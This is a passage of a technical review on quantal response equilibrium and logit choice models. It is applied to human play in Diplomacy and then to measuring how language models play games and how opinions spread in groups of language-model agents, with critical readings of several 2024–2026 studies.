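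### Imitating people in Diplomacy

The magnet can also be a model of how people play. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players move armies around a map of Europe and depend on alliances, so a program trained only by playing copies of itself may develop habits that human partners don't expect. In 2022 Athul Paul Jacob and colleagues developed a method called piKL, which starts from a network trained to imitate human players and searches for better moves while penalising KL divergence from that network's policy.

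With the human policy as the magnet, if people choose one move 60 times as often as another, the two become equally likely only when the rarer move's expected payoff is higher by α ln 60, or about 0.41 at α = 0.1. A smaller α makes the player stronger but less human.

According to the 2022 paper on magnetic mirror descent, piKL is meant to predict human moves more accurately than imitation alone. That is a reasonable goal because an imitator copies mistakes that the person would usually have avoided by thinking ahead. Here the logit formula describes people, as it did for Ortega and Braun, and researchers can measure the default from records of human games. Jacob and colleagues proved that the average of the policies visited during the search converges to a regularised equilibrium even when payoffs are estimated from samples. With magnetic mirror descent, the current policy itself converges,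 and faster, but the proof needs exact payoffs.

### When the players' interests are not opposed

Equilibria are harder to compute outside zero-sum games, and no efficient algorithm is known for finding a Nash equilibrium in every two-player game. Adding enough noise makes the problem easier, but the amount required depends on the game's payoffs, which a learning program may not know in advance.

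Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, found that the difficulty goes away if the players are also risk-averse. In their risk-averse QRE, each player worries that the others' actions will turn out worse than their mixed strategies suggest. One way to model this is to take Ortega and Braun's formula for people who distrust their own beliefs, which uses a negative λ, and apply it to the others' mixed strategies. At λ = −1, an even chance of 0 or 1 is then worth 0.38 to the player instead of 0.5. The players do not treat their own randomising as a risk, because an equilibrium might not exist if they did.

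Mazumdar and colleagues proved that if players are noisy and risk-averse enough, ordinary learning algorithms can find the equilibrium efficiently in any finite game. The required levels of noise and risk aversion do not depend on the payoffs. They also calculated the levels needed to reproduce average human play in 13 laboratory games to within 1%, and these fell in the region their theorem covers. The close fit is weak evidence about people, since the researchers fitted two parameters per player separately for each game. But it does show that the theorem's conditions are fairly realistic for the human play such a model would have to reproduce.

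*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to games with so many situations that a program can only estimate payoffs. A tiny error in the estimates can lead to a completely different Nash equilibrium, whereas the risk-averse equilibrium is unique and changes smoothly. In standard cooperation tasks, the risk-averse programs did about as well as Nash-based ones with the partners they had trained with, and considerably better with new partners. They give up some average payoff, because a player who guards against bad surprises earns less than it could with a perfectly predictable partner.

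## Measuring how language models play games

The developers of Ataraxos chose the strength of its entropy bonus. Nobody sets the payoff responsiveness λ for a chatbot, so researchers have to estimate it from the chatbot's choices, as economists do with people. Some researchers hoped that λ would measure how rational a language model is.

### Estimating λ, and the other temperature

To estimate λ, the researcher writes down what the player expects the opponent to do, works out the expected payoff of each action, and finds the value of λ that makes the recorded choices most probable. The first step is the least reliable, because a model's choices do not show what it expected the opponent to do.

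Language models add a difficulty that people do not. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It gives each candidate token a score z and picks token i with probability proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), where T is the sampling temperature, a setting that the user or the developer controls. Suppose a model must answer a game with a single letter, A or B. The odds of A are exp((z_A − z_B)/T) by the sampling rule and exp(λ(u_A − u_B)) by logit choice. Both describe the same odds, so

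λ = (z_A − z_B) / (T(u_A − u_B)).

If option A's payoff is 1 higher than B's and the model's score for A is 2 higher, the same scores give λ = 2 at temperature T = 1, λ = 4 at T = 0.5 and λ = 20 at T = 0.1.

Huang, Xia and Kong (2026), in *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response*, fitted λ to one language model's choices at three sampling temperatures. The estimate was close to infinite at T = 0, 13.25 at T = 0.5 and 8.93 at T = 1. Lowering T raised λ, but by less than the formula above predicts, since halving T from 1 should have doubled λ to about 17.9. One possible reason is that the formula covers only single-token answers. If a model reasons first, T affects every token of the reasoning, and the answer may be nearly settled by the end.

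Other experiments found a smaller effect of T. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, varied T for two models on two tasks, sorting insurance claims and betting on urns, and detected a change in the fitted sensitivity in two of the four model-task combinations. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that in groups of models that exchange opinions, the fitted β was about the same at T = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. So we cannot remove the effect of T by multiplying λ by T.

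A better approach is to read the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer tokens instead of sampling answers. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) compares the two methods on simulated diaper purchases. Over 1,000 runs at T = 1, both gave nearly the same average market share for one brand, but the estimates from sampled choices varied much more. Below T = 1, sampled choices exaggerated the favourite's share, while the token probabilities tended to stay near the true value. However, many commercial models do not provide access to these probabilities.

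### Truncated QRE: 22 models in 13 games

Even at a fixed T, a bad move can come from careless choice or from a poor forecast of the opponent. Truncated QRE, a variant from Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2009), *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, is meant to separate these causes. In this model, players differ in responsiveness and systematically underestimate the responsiveness of others.

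In *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) applied a version of truncated quantal response equilibrium to language models. Each player has a level of reasoning k. A level-0 player chooses at random, and a level-k player responds by logit choice to a mixture of the lower levels, with responsiveness λₖ = γk. The model is called "truncated" because players' beliefs include only levels below their own. The share of players at level k follows the Poisson formula τᵏ exp(−τ)/k!, where τ is the average level. At τ = 1.5, for example, 22% of players are at level 0, 33% at level 1 and 25% at level 2. The parameter γ is meant to capture the game's difficulty, so that τ measures only reasoning.

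Jia's group ran 22 models, from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen to OpenAI's o1, through 13 one-move decisions. They included zero-sum games, coordination games, prisoner's dilemmas and games with hidden information. Each model played each game 30 times at T = 1, and the researchers fitted τ and γ separately to each game. Three models trained to reason at length, o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, had the highest τ in most games, but none of them led throughout:

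| | Zero-sum game | Coordination, high payoff | Mixed motives | Sequential game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 4.74 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 2.85 |
| o3-mini | 1.31 | 4.23 | 3.35 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.08 | 4.23 | 2.72 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | 1.54 | 0.14 | 1.67 | 0.22 |

Asking a model to think step by step had mixed effects on τ. In the zero-sum game, it raised Claude 3 Opus's τ from 1.13 to 4.26 and lowered GPT-4o's from 1.54 to 0.51. Across the games, models that started with a low τ were most likely to gain. In the one game with human data, 17 of the model set-ups had a higher τ than people.

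These numbers look like measurements of depth, but a little algebra shows that many of them are not. Suppose γ is large and every level above 0 prefers the same one of two actions. Then only level-0 players ever choose the other one, and they do so half the time. The share choosing the preferred action is s = 1 − exp(−τ)/2, so

τ = −ln(2(1 − s)).

With 30 runs, τ is 0.143 if the model chooses the preferred action 17 times, 0.916 if 24 times and 1.322 if 26 times. These values recur in Jia and colleagues' results for several models and games. In those cells, τ only restates the share of the 30 answers that were the preferred action, so it gives no information about what the model believed about its opponent. It is also very noisy, because a model whose true rate of choosing the preferred action is 80% will often choose it 22 to 26 times in 30, which gives a τ between 0.63 and 1.32.

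When all 30 answers agree, the formula gives an infinite τ. If the sum over levels stops at k = 10, the best fit is instead (10!/2)^(1/10), or 4.225. In one of the hidden-information games, six models have a τ of exactly 4.225. Each gave the same answer every time, so the method cannot rank them.

### An audit of a first attempt

In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) re-examined their earlier study, which had proposed λ as a measure of strategic sophistication. They used data from 1,855 games among seven models from 2024 and 2025. The main game was Strategic Claim, a bluffing game in which each of two players receives a private number from 1 to 6, claims that number or a higher one, and sets a threshold at which to challenge the other's claim. The higher claim earns 3. A player who catches a bluff gains 4 and the bluffer loses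 4, while a player who challenges an honest claim loses 2 and the honest player gains 2.

In the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun computed, a player with a 1 claims 5 or 6 with equal probability, a player with a 2 claims 3 or 4, and everyone else is honest. A player has a 1 and claims 6 with probability 1/12, and has a 6 and claims it honestly with probability 1/6, so a third of claims of 6 are bluffs. Challenging a claim of 6 yields 4 × 1/3 − 2 × 2/3 = 0 on average, which leaves the opponent indifferent, as a mixed equilibrium requires. Two thirds of players with a 1, 2 or 3 bluff.

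The first release had used a target of 0.340, derived from payoffs that the game did not have, and reported that the models' bluffing converged to within 4% of it. Much of this apparent convergence came from a software fault. The researchers had limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, and models that reason at length often reached the limit before answering. The program then recorded a default move without raising an error. Kimi K2 returned an empty answer in 1,274 of 1,280 rounds, and each time the program entered an honest-looking claim of 1. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma the default was to defect, so 78% of Kimi K2's recorded moves were defections it had not chosen. The first release had given it a λ of 1.10 in that game and described its "strategic defection timing".

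Five models have usable data in Strategic Claim after the empty answers are removed. Pechon-Elkins and Chun compared several methods of predicting whether a model holding a 1, 2 or 3 would bluff. They fitted each method to 70% of the games and tested it on the rest. The last three columns give the geometric mean of the probabilities that each method assigned to what the model did. A coin flip would score 50%.

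| | Bluff rate | λ, all claims | Model's own rate | Equilibrium rate of 2/3 | QRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 53.8% | 54.1% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.71 | 0.77 | 54.4% | 54.3% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 52.2% | 52.5% | 50.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.29 | 0.85 | 54.6% | 40.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.11 | 1.11 | 69.6% | 36.1% | 50.0% |

Each model's bluffing rate alone predicted its play in new games at least as well as any QRE tested. The equilibrium rate predicted as well only for models that bluffed about two thirds of the time, and even those models bluffed on the wrong numbers. Claude Haiku bluffed 50% of the time with a 1, 82% with a 2 and 88% with a 3, while in equilibrium a player with a 3 never bluffs. GPT-4o-mini had the highest λ of the five models, but its bluffing rate was the furthest from equilibrium.

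The fitted λ also depended on how the researchers coded the choice. It was between 0.53 and 1.11 when the options were all six possible claims, but fell to zero for almost every model when the options were only "bluff" and "honest".

This result is weaker evidence against QRE than it first appears. The corrected release still calculates λ with the first release's payoffs, which differ from those the models saw, and it replaces the opponent's behaviour with a fixed formula for how likely a challenge seems. The model that failed was therefore logit choice with the wrong payoffs and assumed beliefs. A proper QRE of the real game might do better, although it would still have to explain why Claude Haiku bluffed most with a 3.

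In the prisoner's dilemma, every usable estimate of λ is zero, with upper bounds of 0.002 or less. A λ of zero implies random choice, but the models cooperated in about nine rounds out of ten. The payoff measure mostly rated defection higher, and logit choice cannot make the lower-rated action more likely, so the closest fit is λ = 0. An estimate of zero can therefore come from a consistent player whose goals the modeller has got wrong.

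The wording of the rules also affected how often GPT-4o-mini bluffed. It bluffed 8% of the time when the prompt presented the game as a story, used the word "bluff" and gave a worked example, and 65–67% of the time when the prompt described the same incentives more drily. Claude Haiku bluffed 58–59% of the time under all three wordings. Sampling temperature had no clear effect on Claude Haiku either, but that test had only ten games per setting and could have missed a moderate effect.

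### Answers that only look random

Researchers can give a language model exactly the same choice many times without it remembering earlier trials, which is rarely possible with people. They can therefore check whether a 50% share comes from random choice or from a mixture of fixed habits. Researchers cannot distinguish these from pooled human data.

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, ran this check on six recent models with the matching pennies game that Goeree and Holt's subjects played once. Row's prize for matching on Top was 2, 4 or 8 times a base amount. Foster gave the models each version in 12 wordings, which varied the letters for the actions and their order in the prompt, and repeated each wording in fresh conversations.

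When the prize was 8 times the base amount, the models chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of their replies after reasoning. This is close to the human subjects' 96% and, like it, above what a logit QRE with a single λ allows. With a prize of 2, where the game is symmetric, Row chose Top about half the time, as in equilibrium, but this was because Foster alternated the order of the actions in the prompt. Gemma 4 picked whichever action came first in all 1,440 replies, and the other models almost always did the same. A logit QRE fits the pooled data perfectly at every λ but doesn't describe the rule that produced them.

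Foster also multiplied all the prizes by ten, which under logit choice has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten. If the prize for Top is 8 times the base amount and λ is 0.03 per dollar, logit choice implies that Column chooses Left 47% of the time when the base amount is $10 and 17% when it is $100. In the experiment, multiplying the prizes by ten changed no model's average share by more than 4.4 percentage points. The models seem to have responded mainly to the ratios between prizes, as people did in the centipede game. But the prizes were imaginary, and people also respond less to the scale of payoffs when the payoffs are imaginary than when they are real.

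Part of the trouble is that the models cannot reliably randomise on request. Foster told them to choose one letter with a stated probability, such as 1/4, and the other otherwise. None of the six did this reliably without a random-number tool. With the tool they came close to the stated probability, but in the game most still played in ways that an observant opponent could exploit. This affects any equilibrium model of language models, because a player using a mixed strategy must carry out the mixture as well as find it.

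### Correlated QRE

Logit QRE assumes that the players randomise independently. Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, drop this assumption by combining QRE with the older idea of correlated equilibrium. Imagine a mediator who draws a pair of actions from a known joint distribution ρ and privately tells each player which action to take. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the other obeys. Correlated QRE allows small gains. For each player i and recommended action a, the gain from switching to any alternative b must satisfy

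Σ ρ(a, c) × [uᵢ(b, c) − uᵢ(a, c)] ≤ γᵢₐ,

where c runs over the opponent's actions and γᵢₐ is a slack of zero or more. Many distributions meet these conditions. By Jaynes's rule, the prediction is the one with the most entropy, and there is exactly one for each set of slacks. If every outcome has some positive probability, the solution is again an exponential. The exponent adds up, over players and alternatives, the payoff from the chosen action minus the payoff from the alternative, each multiplied by the multiplier of its constraint.

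The partners' effort game shows how this produces correlation. High effort gives a player a payoff 0.6 higher than low effort if the partner also chooses high, and 0.4 lower otherwise. Under the uniform distribution, each outcome has probability 0.25, and a player told to choose low effort would gain 0.6 × 0.25 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05 by choosing high instead. The entropy rule therefore predicts uniform play if the slack is at least 0.05. If the slack is zero, the rule puts 25% on both choosing high, 32% on both choosing low and 21% on each mismatch. The partners then match 57% of the time, compared with 50% for independent players with the same individual frequencies.

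Zhao and colleagues tested the model on Selten and Chmura's twelve games, for which human data already existed. They collected 201,600 decisions from six OpenAI models, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5. Each decision was a separate request with no history. They then fitted both kinds of QRE to the observed frequencies of the four outcomes. The table gives the average KL divergence between the observed and fitted frequencies, so lower is better.

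| Players | Data sets | Correlated QRE | Logit QRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans against humans | 12 | 0.0040 | 0.0093 |
| AI against AI | 432 | 0.235 | 0.243 |
| Human against AI (constructed) | 144 | 0.100 | 0.089 |

No human played an AI model for the last row. Zhao and colleagues instead multiplied the human frequencies by the models' frequencies, so the two sides are independent by construction. Logit QRE assumes this independence, so its better performance on that row is little evidence of how people and AI models would play together.

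The gain on human data is 57%, but the researchers measured all the errors on the same data they used to fit the parameters. Correlated QRE has four slacks in a two-by-two game, one for each action of each player, while the distribution it has to match has only three independent numbers. The entropy rule still prevents a perfect fit, but four adjustable parameters give correlated QRE a large advantage over logit, which has only λ. A version with one slack for all players is a fairer comparison. Its gain over logit is much smaller, with an average error of 0.0072 compared with 0.0093, and logit fits some individual games far better. In the third game, the error is 0.0002 for logit and 0.0356 for the one-slack version.

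Correlation probably explains little of the advantage in AI play, because two separate requests with no shared signal or history have almost no way to coordinate. The human groups could have become correlated over 200 rounds, and averaging groups that play differently creates correlation by itself. The average gain of 0.007 for AI against AI comes mainly from the seventh game. Logit QRE is slightly better on average over the other eleven.

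A more basic problem is that both models fit AI play much worse than human play, with errors about 26 times as large for logit QRE and 59 times as large for correlated QRE. Chance can't explain this, because with 200 pairs of moves per data set, sampling noise alone would produce an average error of only about 0.0075. The likelier cause is that language models often give nearly the same answer every time. These twelve games have only mixed equilibria, so if both sides play one fixed action, at least one of them is choosing the worse of its two actions. No logit QRE gives a worse action more than half the probability, so logit QRE's error in such a case is at least ln 2, or 0.69. A maximum-entropy rule also tends not to put almost all the probability on one outcome.

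The sampling settings may have exaggerated this sameness. Zhao and colleagues requested T = 0.8 and a top-p of 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 95% probability. For a one-letter answer, T = 0.8 raises a probability of 80% to 85%, and the two settings together raise any probability above about 91% to 100%. A model with a slight tendency to vary its move could therefore appear never to vary it.

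Zhao and colleagues also tried larger games, where correlated QRE had a lower average error than logit QRE in six out of seven. Two of those six results cannot be right as reported. Logit QRE with λ = 0 predicts uniform play, and in a game with nine outcomes the KL error of a uniform prediction is at most ln 9, or 2.2. Since λ = 0 was among the values they searched, the best logit fit cannot have a larger error than that, yet its reported average error in the three-action game is 10.6. In one of the five-action games the reported error is 7.4, and the maximum is 3.2. The logit fits must have failed in both games. The remaining results still favour correlated QRE in four games out of five and in all 56 three-player comparisons, though it again has many more parameters.

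### Summary or trait

A fitted λ usefully summarises behaviour under fixed conditions. If two models face the same payoffs, wording and sampling temperature, the one with the higher λ changes its answers more sharply as the payoffs change. Helzner argues for this limited use. The method can support comparisons within one design, such as the same model at two settings, but not a ranking of models by rationality.

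Even as a summary, λ needs to be reported with the scale of payoffs. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, report a λ of about 6.7 for GPT-4 and 4.5 for Llama 3. They calculated each value as the inverse of the smallest payoff difference the model could reliably detect, in a game where typical payoffs were fractions of 1. These values are several times the largest one in the audit, but the difference is not evidence about the models because λ depends on the payoff scale. Pechon-Elkins and Chun removed their earlier comparison with human λ values for the same reason.

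A higher λ isn't always better, either. Huang and colleagues asked a model the same questions several times and took a majority vote. With three or more answers per question, the vote was more accurate at T = 0.5 than at T = 0, where the model tends to repeat the same mistake. At T = 0.5, the variation among answers gives some indication of how sure the model was.

λ would count as a trait of a model if it stayed roughly the same when the game or the prompt changed, but so far it has not. The same models have a clearly positive λ in the bluffing game and a λ of zero in the prisoner's dilemma. o1's average level of reasoning ranges from 0.07 to 4.74 across Jia and colleagues' games, and a drier prompt raises GPT-4o-mini's bluffing eightfold. Jia and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's τ was higher when the prompt gave it a female persona than a male one. People's λ also varies widely between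 games.

A model's own bluff rate predicted new rounds of the same game under the same wording, but the audit tested nothing further, so there is little basis for replacing λ with this simpler measure and calling it a trait. The more demanding test is to estimate λ in one game and use it to predict choices in another, as Capra and colleagues did for human players in their pricing experiment. Neither Jia and colleagues, who fitted every game separately, nor Zhao and colleagues, who fitted every data set separately, attempted this. The test would be easy to run on a language model, since researchers could read the token probabilities in one set of games, fix λ, and predict the choices in games with new payoffs and new wording.

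## Opinions in groups of language-model agents

The λ estimates in the previous section came from language models answering alone. Developers also run many models together as agents that read one another's messages, and an agent may change its answer after seeing what the others think. In three studies, researchers fitted equations for magnets to such groups, starting from the mean-field equation for conformity, m = tanh(β(m + h)), where m is the average opinion, β is the strength of conformity and h is the bias towards one side.

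### The pull of the majority

*AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2025) begins with a choice between two meaningless labels, k and z, neither of which is correct. Half the agents start with each label. At every step the program picks one agent at random, shows it a list of the other agents and their labels, and asks it to choose a label. The agent has no memory and isn't shown its own earlier choice. The program also swaps the two labels at random to cancel any bias toward one letter.

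The researchers recorded how often an agent picked the first label at each value of m. In groups of 50, nine of the ten models roughly followed

P(m) = ½(1 + tanh(βm)).

Unlike the other models, GPT-3.5 Turbo leaned against small majorities. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. In 20 runs per model, groups of GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus always became unanimous within ten rounds of revisions, while groups of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did.

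A majority forms when β exceeds 1, but unanimity requires a larger β. Once nearly everyone agrees, an agent that revises its opinion picks the minority label with probability of about exp(−2β), so a group of N agents has about N·exp(−2β) dissenters at any time. That number falls to one at β = ½ ln N, which is 1.96 for 50 agents and 3.45 for 1,000. Well below this threshold, the group becomes unanimous only by a rare coincidence, and the wait for it grows exponentially with N.

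For most models β also fell as the group grew, so each of these models had a critical size beyond which the group stopped reaching unanimity. It was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still above the threshold with 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. The researchers also let 150 Llama agents split into two groups whenever they failed to agree, and the groups kept splitting until they were small enough to agree.

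Poor counting does not explain the limit, because GPT-4 Turbo conforms far more than GPT-3.5 Turbo but counted no better. When the researchers asked for the most frequent letter in a nearly balanced list of 501 letters, GPT-4 Turbo was right 75% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo 80%.

De Marzo and colleagues compare the critical sizes with Dunbar's number, the roughly 200 personal relationships a human can maintain. The comparison is loose, because Dunbar's number does not come from this task and nobody ran the experiment on people. Unanimity is also a strict standard, since at β = 3 a group of 1,000 would fall short of it with only two or three dissenters.

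The curve also depends on the prompt. With two of five wordings, tanh does not describe the curve for Llama 3 70B. With the labels "yes" and "no", the models' bias toward "yes" was too strong to cancel by swapping the labels.

### Locked against their own bias

The same three researchers and two colleagues studied such biases in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. They kept the design but replaced the letters with 100 pairs of opinions, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", and a few harmless pairs such as "cats" and "dogs". They tested nine models in groups of 50 and fitted the same curve to each combination of model and pair, with m + h in place of m to allow for a bias. Almost all the curves fitted well, and after rescaling they coincided.

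In the mean-field theory, a group can stay locked against a bias smaller than a limit that grows with β. The limit is easier to interpret as the behaviour of one agent whose peers are evenly split:

| β | Largest bias that a majority can override | Chance of choosing the favoured side when peers are evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 93% |

At β = 3 and h = 0.4, an agent picks its favoured opinion 92% of the time when its peers are evenly split, but only about 4% of the time when the group has settled on the other opinion.

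More than 60% of the opinion pairs were inside the limit for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. For example, Gemma groups that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always settled on self-identification. When 90% of the agents started with biological sex classification, nearly every group kept that opinion. When the options were renewable energy and fossil fuels, Gemma groups chose renewable energy from every starting split.

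The researchers then checked the limit against new simulations. For each model they picked 20 pairs at random and started ten groups with 95% of the agents on the disfavoured side. Groups inside the limit mostly stayed on that side, and groups outside it returned to the side they were biased towards. This is a good test because the researchers estimated β and h from the replies of single agents and did not adjust them to fit the group runs.

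They also found hysteresis by adding agents that never changed their opinion to a group and later removing them. When the pair was inside the limit, a large enough bloc of these agents moved the group to the other side, and the group stayed there after the bloc left. Outside the limit, the group returned to its original side. The theory predicted the required bloc size fairly well on average, though individual cases scattered around the prediction.

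The researchers call a locked group "misaligned", meaning only that it holds the opinion opposite to the one it would reach from an even start. A group that prefers dogs to cats against its bias would count. The experiment did not test whether a majority can persuade agents to help with something harmful.

The two studies found different effects of group size. In the later one, β stayed level or rose slightly between 20 and 500 agents in the three models tested, while the bias tended to shrink. These trends would make larger groups easier to lock. The later study used newer models and meaningful opinions, and either could explain the difference. Changing the wording of the prompt can also move a pair across the limit.

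### How much of the fit is guaranteed

In these experiments, all agents run the same model, see every other agent's opinion, and revise their own opinions one at a time. Under these conditions, the group behaves like a system in equilibrium even if the response curve does not come from a model of magnets.

Suppose each agent picks opinion A with probability P(k) when k of the others support A, where P is any function strictly between 0 and 1. For two arrangements that differ only in one agent's opinion, the rate of switching from B to A divided by the rate of switching back is P(k)/(1 − P(k)). This ratio depends only on k, so the logarithms of the ratios add up to the same total along every route between two arrangements. The total is a potential function, and detailed balance holds. Any such P therefore gives a Gibbs distribution over the group's arrangements, with an energy that depends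 on P.

The evidence for the magnet model in particular is therefore the shape of the curve. With two adjustable parameters, tanh is the logistic curve that statisticians fit to almost any yes-or-no response whose probability rises smoothly from 0 to 1. It summarizes well how these language models react to a majority, but the fit is not evidence of a particular mechanism inside them.

The argument also assumes that agents respond only to how many others hold each opinion. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), agents conformed more to a wrong answer when the majority belonged to their own group than when it belonged to another group. A model of such agents has to include who is speaking to whom.

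### Friendly and unfriendly neighbours

El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, built that into the network. They simulated 9,600 communities of 32 agents, using four small models: GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3n, Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each agent exchanged messages with three or four others on average. The prompt labelled some neighbours as sources the agent tends to agree with and others as sources it tends to disagree with.

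Two thirds of the communities discussed competition mathematics and one third discussed politics. For mathematics, each agent saw a worked solution to a different problem and chose between two answers to a shared one. For politics, each agent had a person's profile and agreed or disagreed with a statement. In each of eight rounds, every agent read its neighbours' latest messages, voted five times, took the majority of its votes as its opinion, and wrote two sentences supporting it. The researchers kept only questions on which the agents' first answers varied a lot, so the results describe contested questions.

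Let sᵢ be agent i's opinion, +1 or −1, and let Jᵢⱼ be +1 for a friendly tie, −1 for an unfriendly one and 0 for none. The energy is

E = −½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ − Σᵢ gᵢsᵢ,

where gᵢ is agent i's own leaning, which the researchers estimate from its profile and the question. Friends who agree lower the energy, and so do opponents who disagree. The matching update rule is

P(sᵢ = +1) = 1/(1 + exp(−(β Σⱼ Jᵢⱼsⱼ + gᵢ))).

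This version's single coupling, β, makes an unfriendly neighbour repel exactly as strongly as a friendly one attracts. Because the agents did not behave that way, El and colleagues added separate couplings for friendly ties, for unfriendly ties, and for having any tie at all. The predictions depend only on two combinations of these couplings, the total weight of a friendly neighbour and the total weight of an unfriendly one. The table converts the fitted weights into the chance that an otherwise undecided agent takes the side of its only neighbour.

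| | Mathematics, friendly | Mathematics, unfriendly | Politics, friendly | Politics, unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 95% | 54% | 95% | 38% |
| Gemma 3n | 78% | 67% | 73% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 87% | 62% | 85% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 59% | 91% | 58% |

Most agents moved slightly towards neighbours whom the prompt told them they usually disagree with. Only GPT-4o mini on politics clearly moved away. A single coupling does not fit these results, because it would require the friendly and unfriendly figures to add up to 100%. Because repulsion is so weak, two opposing camps rarely stay apart, and the communities drift towards consensus.

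### Predicting one round and predicting eight

El and colleagues fitted the rule to half of the questions and tested it on the rest. Since agents seldom change their answers, a forecast of "no change" would look accurate. The researchers corrected for this by averaging the accuracy over four cases: agents that keep each of the two answers, and agents that switch to each. A forecast of "no change" then scores 50% one round ahead. The table gives the results for mathematics questions on random networks not used for fitting. The first number in each cell is the accuracy one round ahead, and the second is the accuracy over the whole run when the model is given only the initial opinions.

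| Forecast | GPT-4o mini | Gemma 3n | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50.0 / 55.0 | 50.0 / 62.2 | 50.0 / 53.2 | 50.0 / 56.8 |
| Own leaning and group average | 65.3 / 55.5 | 72.7 / 68.3 | 73.4 / 61.1 | 64.5 / 60.5 |
| One coupling | 67.8 / 60.4 | 59.7 / 59.2 | 49.8 / 48.3 | 50.6 / 50.0 |
| Three couplings | 85.0 / 65.9 | 80.8 / 68.4 | 85.2 / 64.2 | 76.4 / 60.8 |

When predicting one round ahead, the forecast with three couplings beat the next best one by 8 to 17 points. Over whole runs, the group average alone did almost as well for Gemma and Llama. For political statements, the three-coupling forecast led by 1 to 10 points over whole runs. Knowing the network therefore helps a great deal in predicting an agent's next answer, but often only a little in predicting the group's opinions several rounds later.

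The rule also worked on kinds of network absent from the fitting data for GPT-4o mini, the only model El and colleagues tested this way. Its predictions one round ahead were between 85% and 98% accurate. On two of these networks, which were regular grids with only friendly ties, the accuracy of a single coupling one round ahead was within about four percentage points of that of three couplings. This supports the explanation that the simpler rule fails because of unfriendly ties.

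A final experiment mixed 32 agents running GPT-5.6 Sol with 32 running DeepSeek-V4-Flash on one network. The three-coupling rule predicted the next round with 80% accuracy on mathematics and 82% on politics. The researchers refitted the rule to this group, so the result shows that the same formula suits stronger models and a mixed group, but not that couplings measured in one group carry over to another. Over whole runs on mathematics, the forecast from the group average did better than the rule, with 70.9% against 67.4%.

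### Agents with the correct answer

On mathematics questions, more communities moved from a wrong majority to a right one than the reverse. To find out why, El and colleagues let the strength of a neighbour's influence depend on whether the neighbour was currently right. In all four language models, friendly neighbours attracted more strongly when they were right, and unfriendly neighbours repelled more strongly when they were wrong. For GPT-4o mini, the coupling to friendly neighbours was 2.29 when they were right and 1.98 when they were wrong.

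An ordinary magnet has no units that pull harder because they are right, so this looks like a departure from physics. A little algebra removes the difference. Let y be the correct answer, +1 or −1. A correct neighbour has s = y and contributes 2.29y, and a wrong one has s = −y and contributes −1.98y. Both cases equal

2.135s + 0.155y.

The first term is an ordinary coupling of average strength. The second is a constant push towards the truth that does not depend on the neighbour's opinion. The rule therefore still describes a magnet in an external field, which is stronger for agents with more ties.

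This weakens the conclusion that correct agents are more persuasive. The same numbers would arise if agents became better at the problem after reading any messages about it. They could also arise if a model is inclined to the right answer from the start, since gᵢ is a rough estimate from 16 fitted weights and cannot reflect which answer to a new problem is correct. For GPT-4o mini, the push totals about 0.4 for an agent with an average number of ties, half of them friendly, which makes an otherwise undecided agent right 60% of the time. An experimenter could separate the explanations by writing the messages, so that the same agent receives equally good arguments from correct and incorrect neighbours.

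### Revising all at once

Blume's Gibbs distribution requires players to revise one at a time, but the agents in the main experiment all revised together, which can make a large difference. For example, suppose two friendly agents have no leanings of their own and each copies the other with probability 0.95, as GPT-4o mini does. In the long run, they agree 95% of the time if they take turns, but only half the time if they revise together, because a pair that disagrees usually swaps answers and goes on disagreeing.

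The energy function above therefore does not apply to the main experiment. When ties are mutual, simultaneous revision still has a long-run Gibbs distribution, but with a different energy, which gives agreement and disagreement equal weight for this pair. In most settings, the most common agents were those who never changed their minds, followed by those who changed more than twice. Some of these repeated changes may come from the simultaneous schedule.

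El and colleagues also ran GPT-4o mini communities in which agents revised their opinions at random moments. They used a version of the rule that allows for agents who have not yet had a turn. Over whole runs on new networks, it correctly predicted 78.5% of opinions on politics and 65.9% on mathematics. Predicting no change was correct for 76.9% and 65.0%. The rule improved on that by only one or two percentage points because few agents switched in any round.

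### The same group, run again

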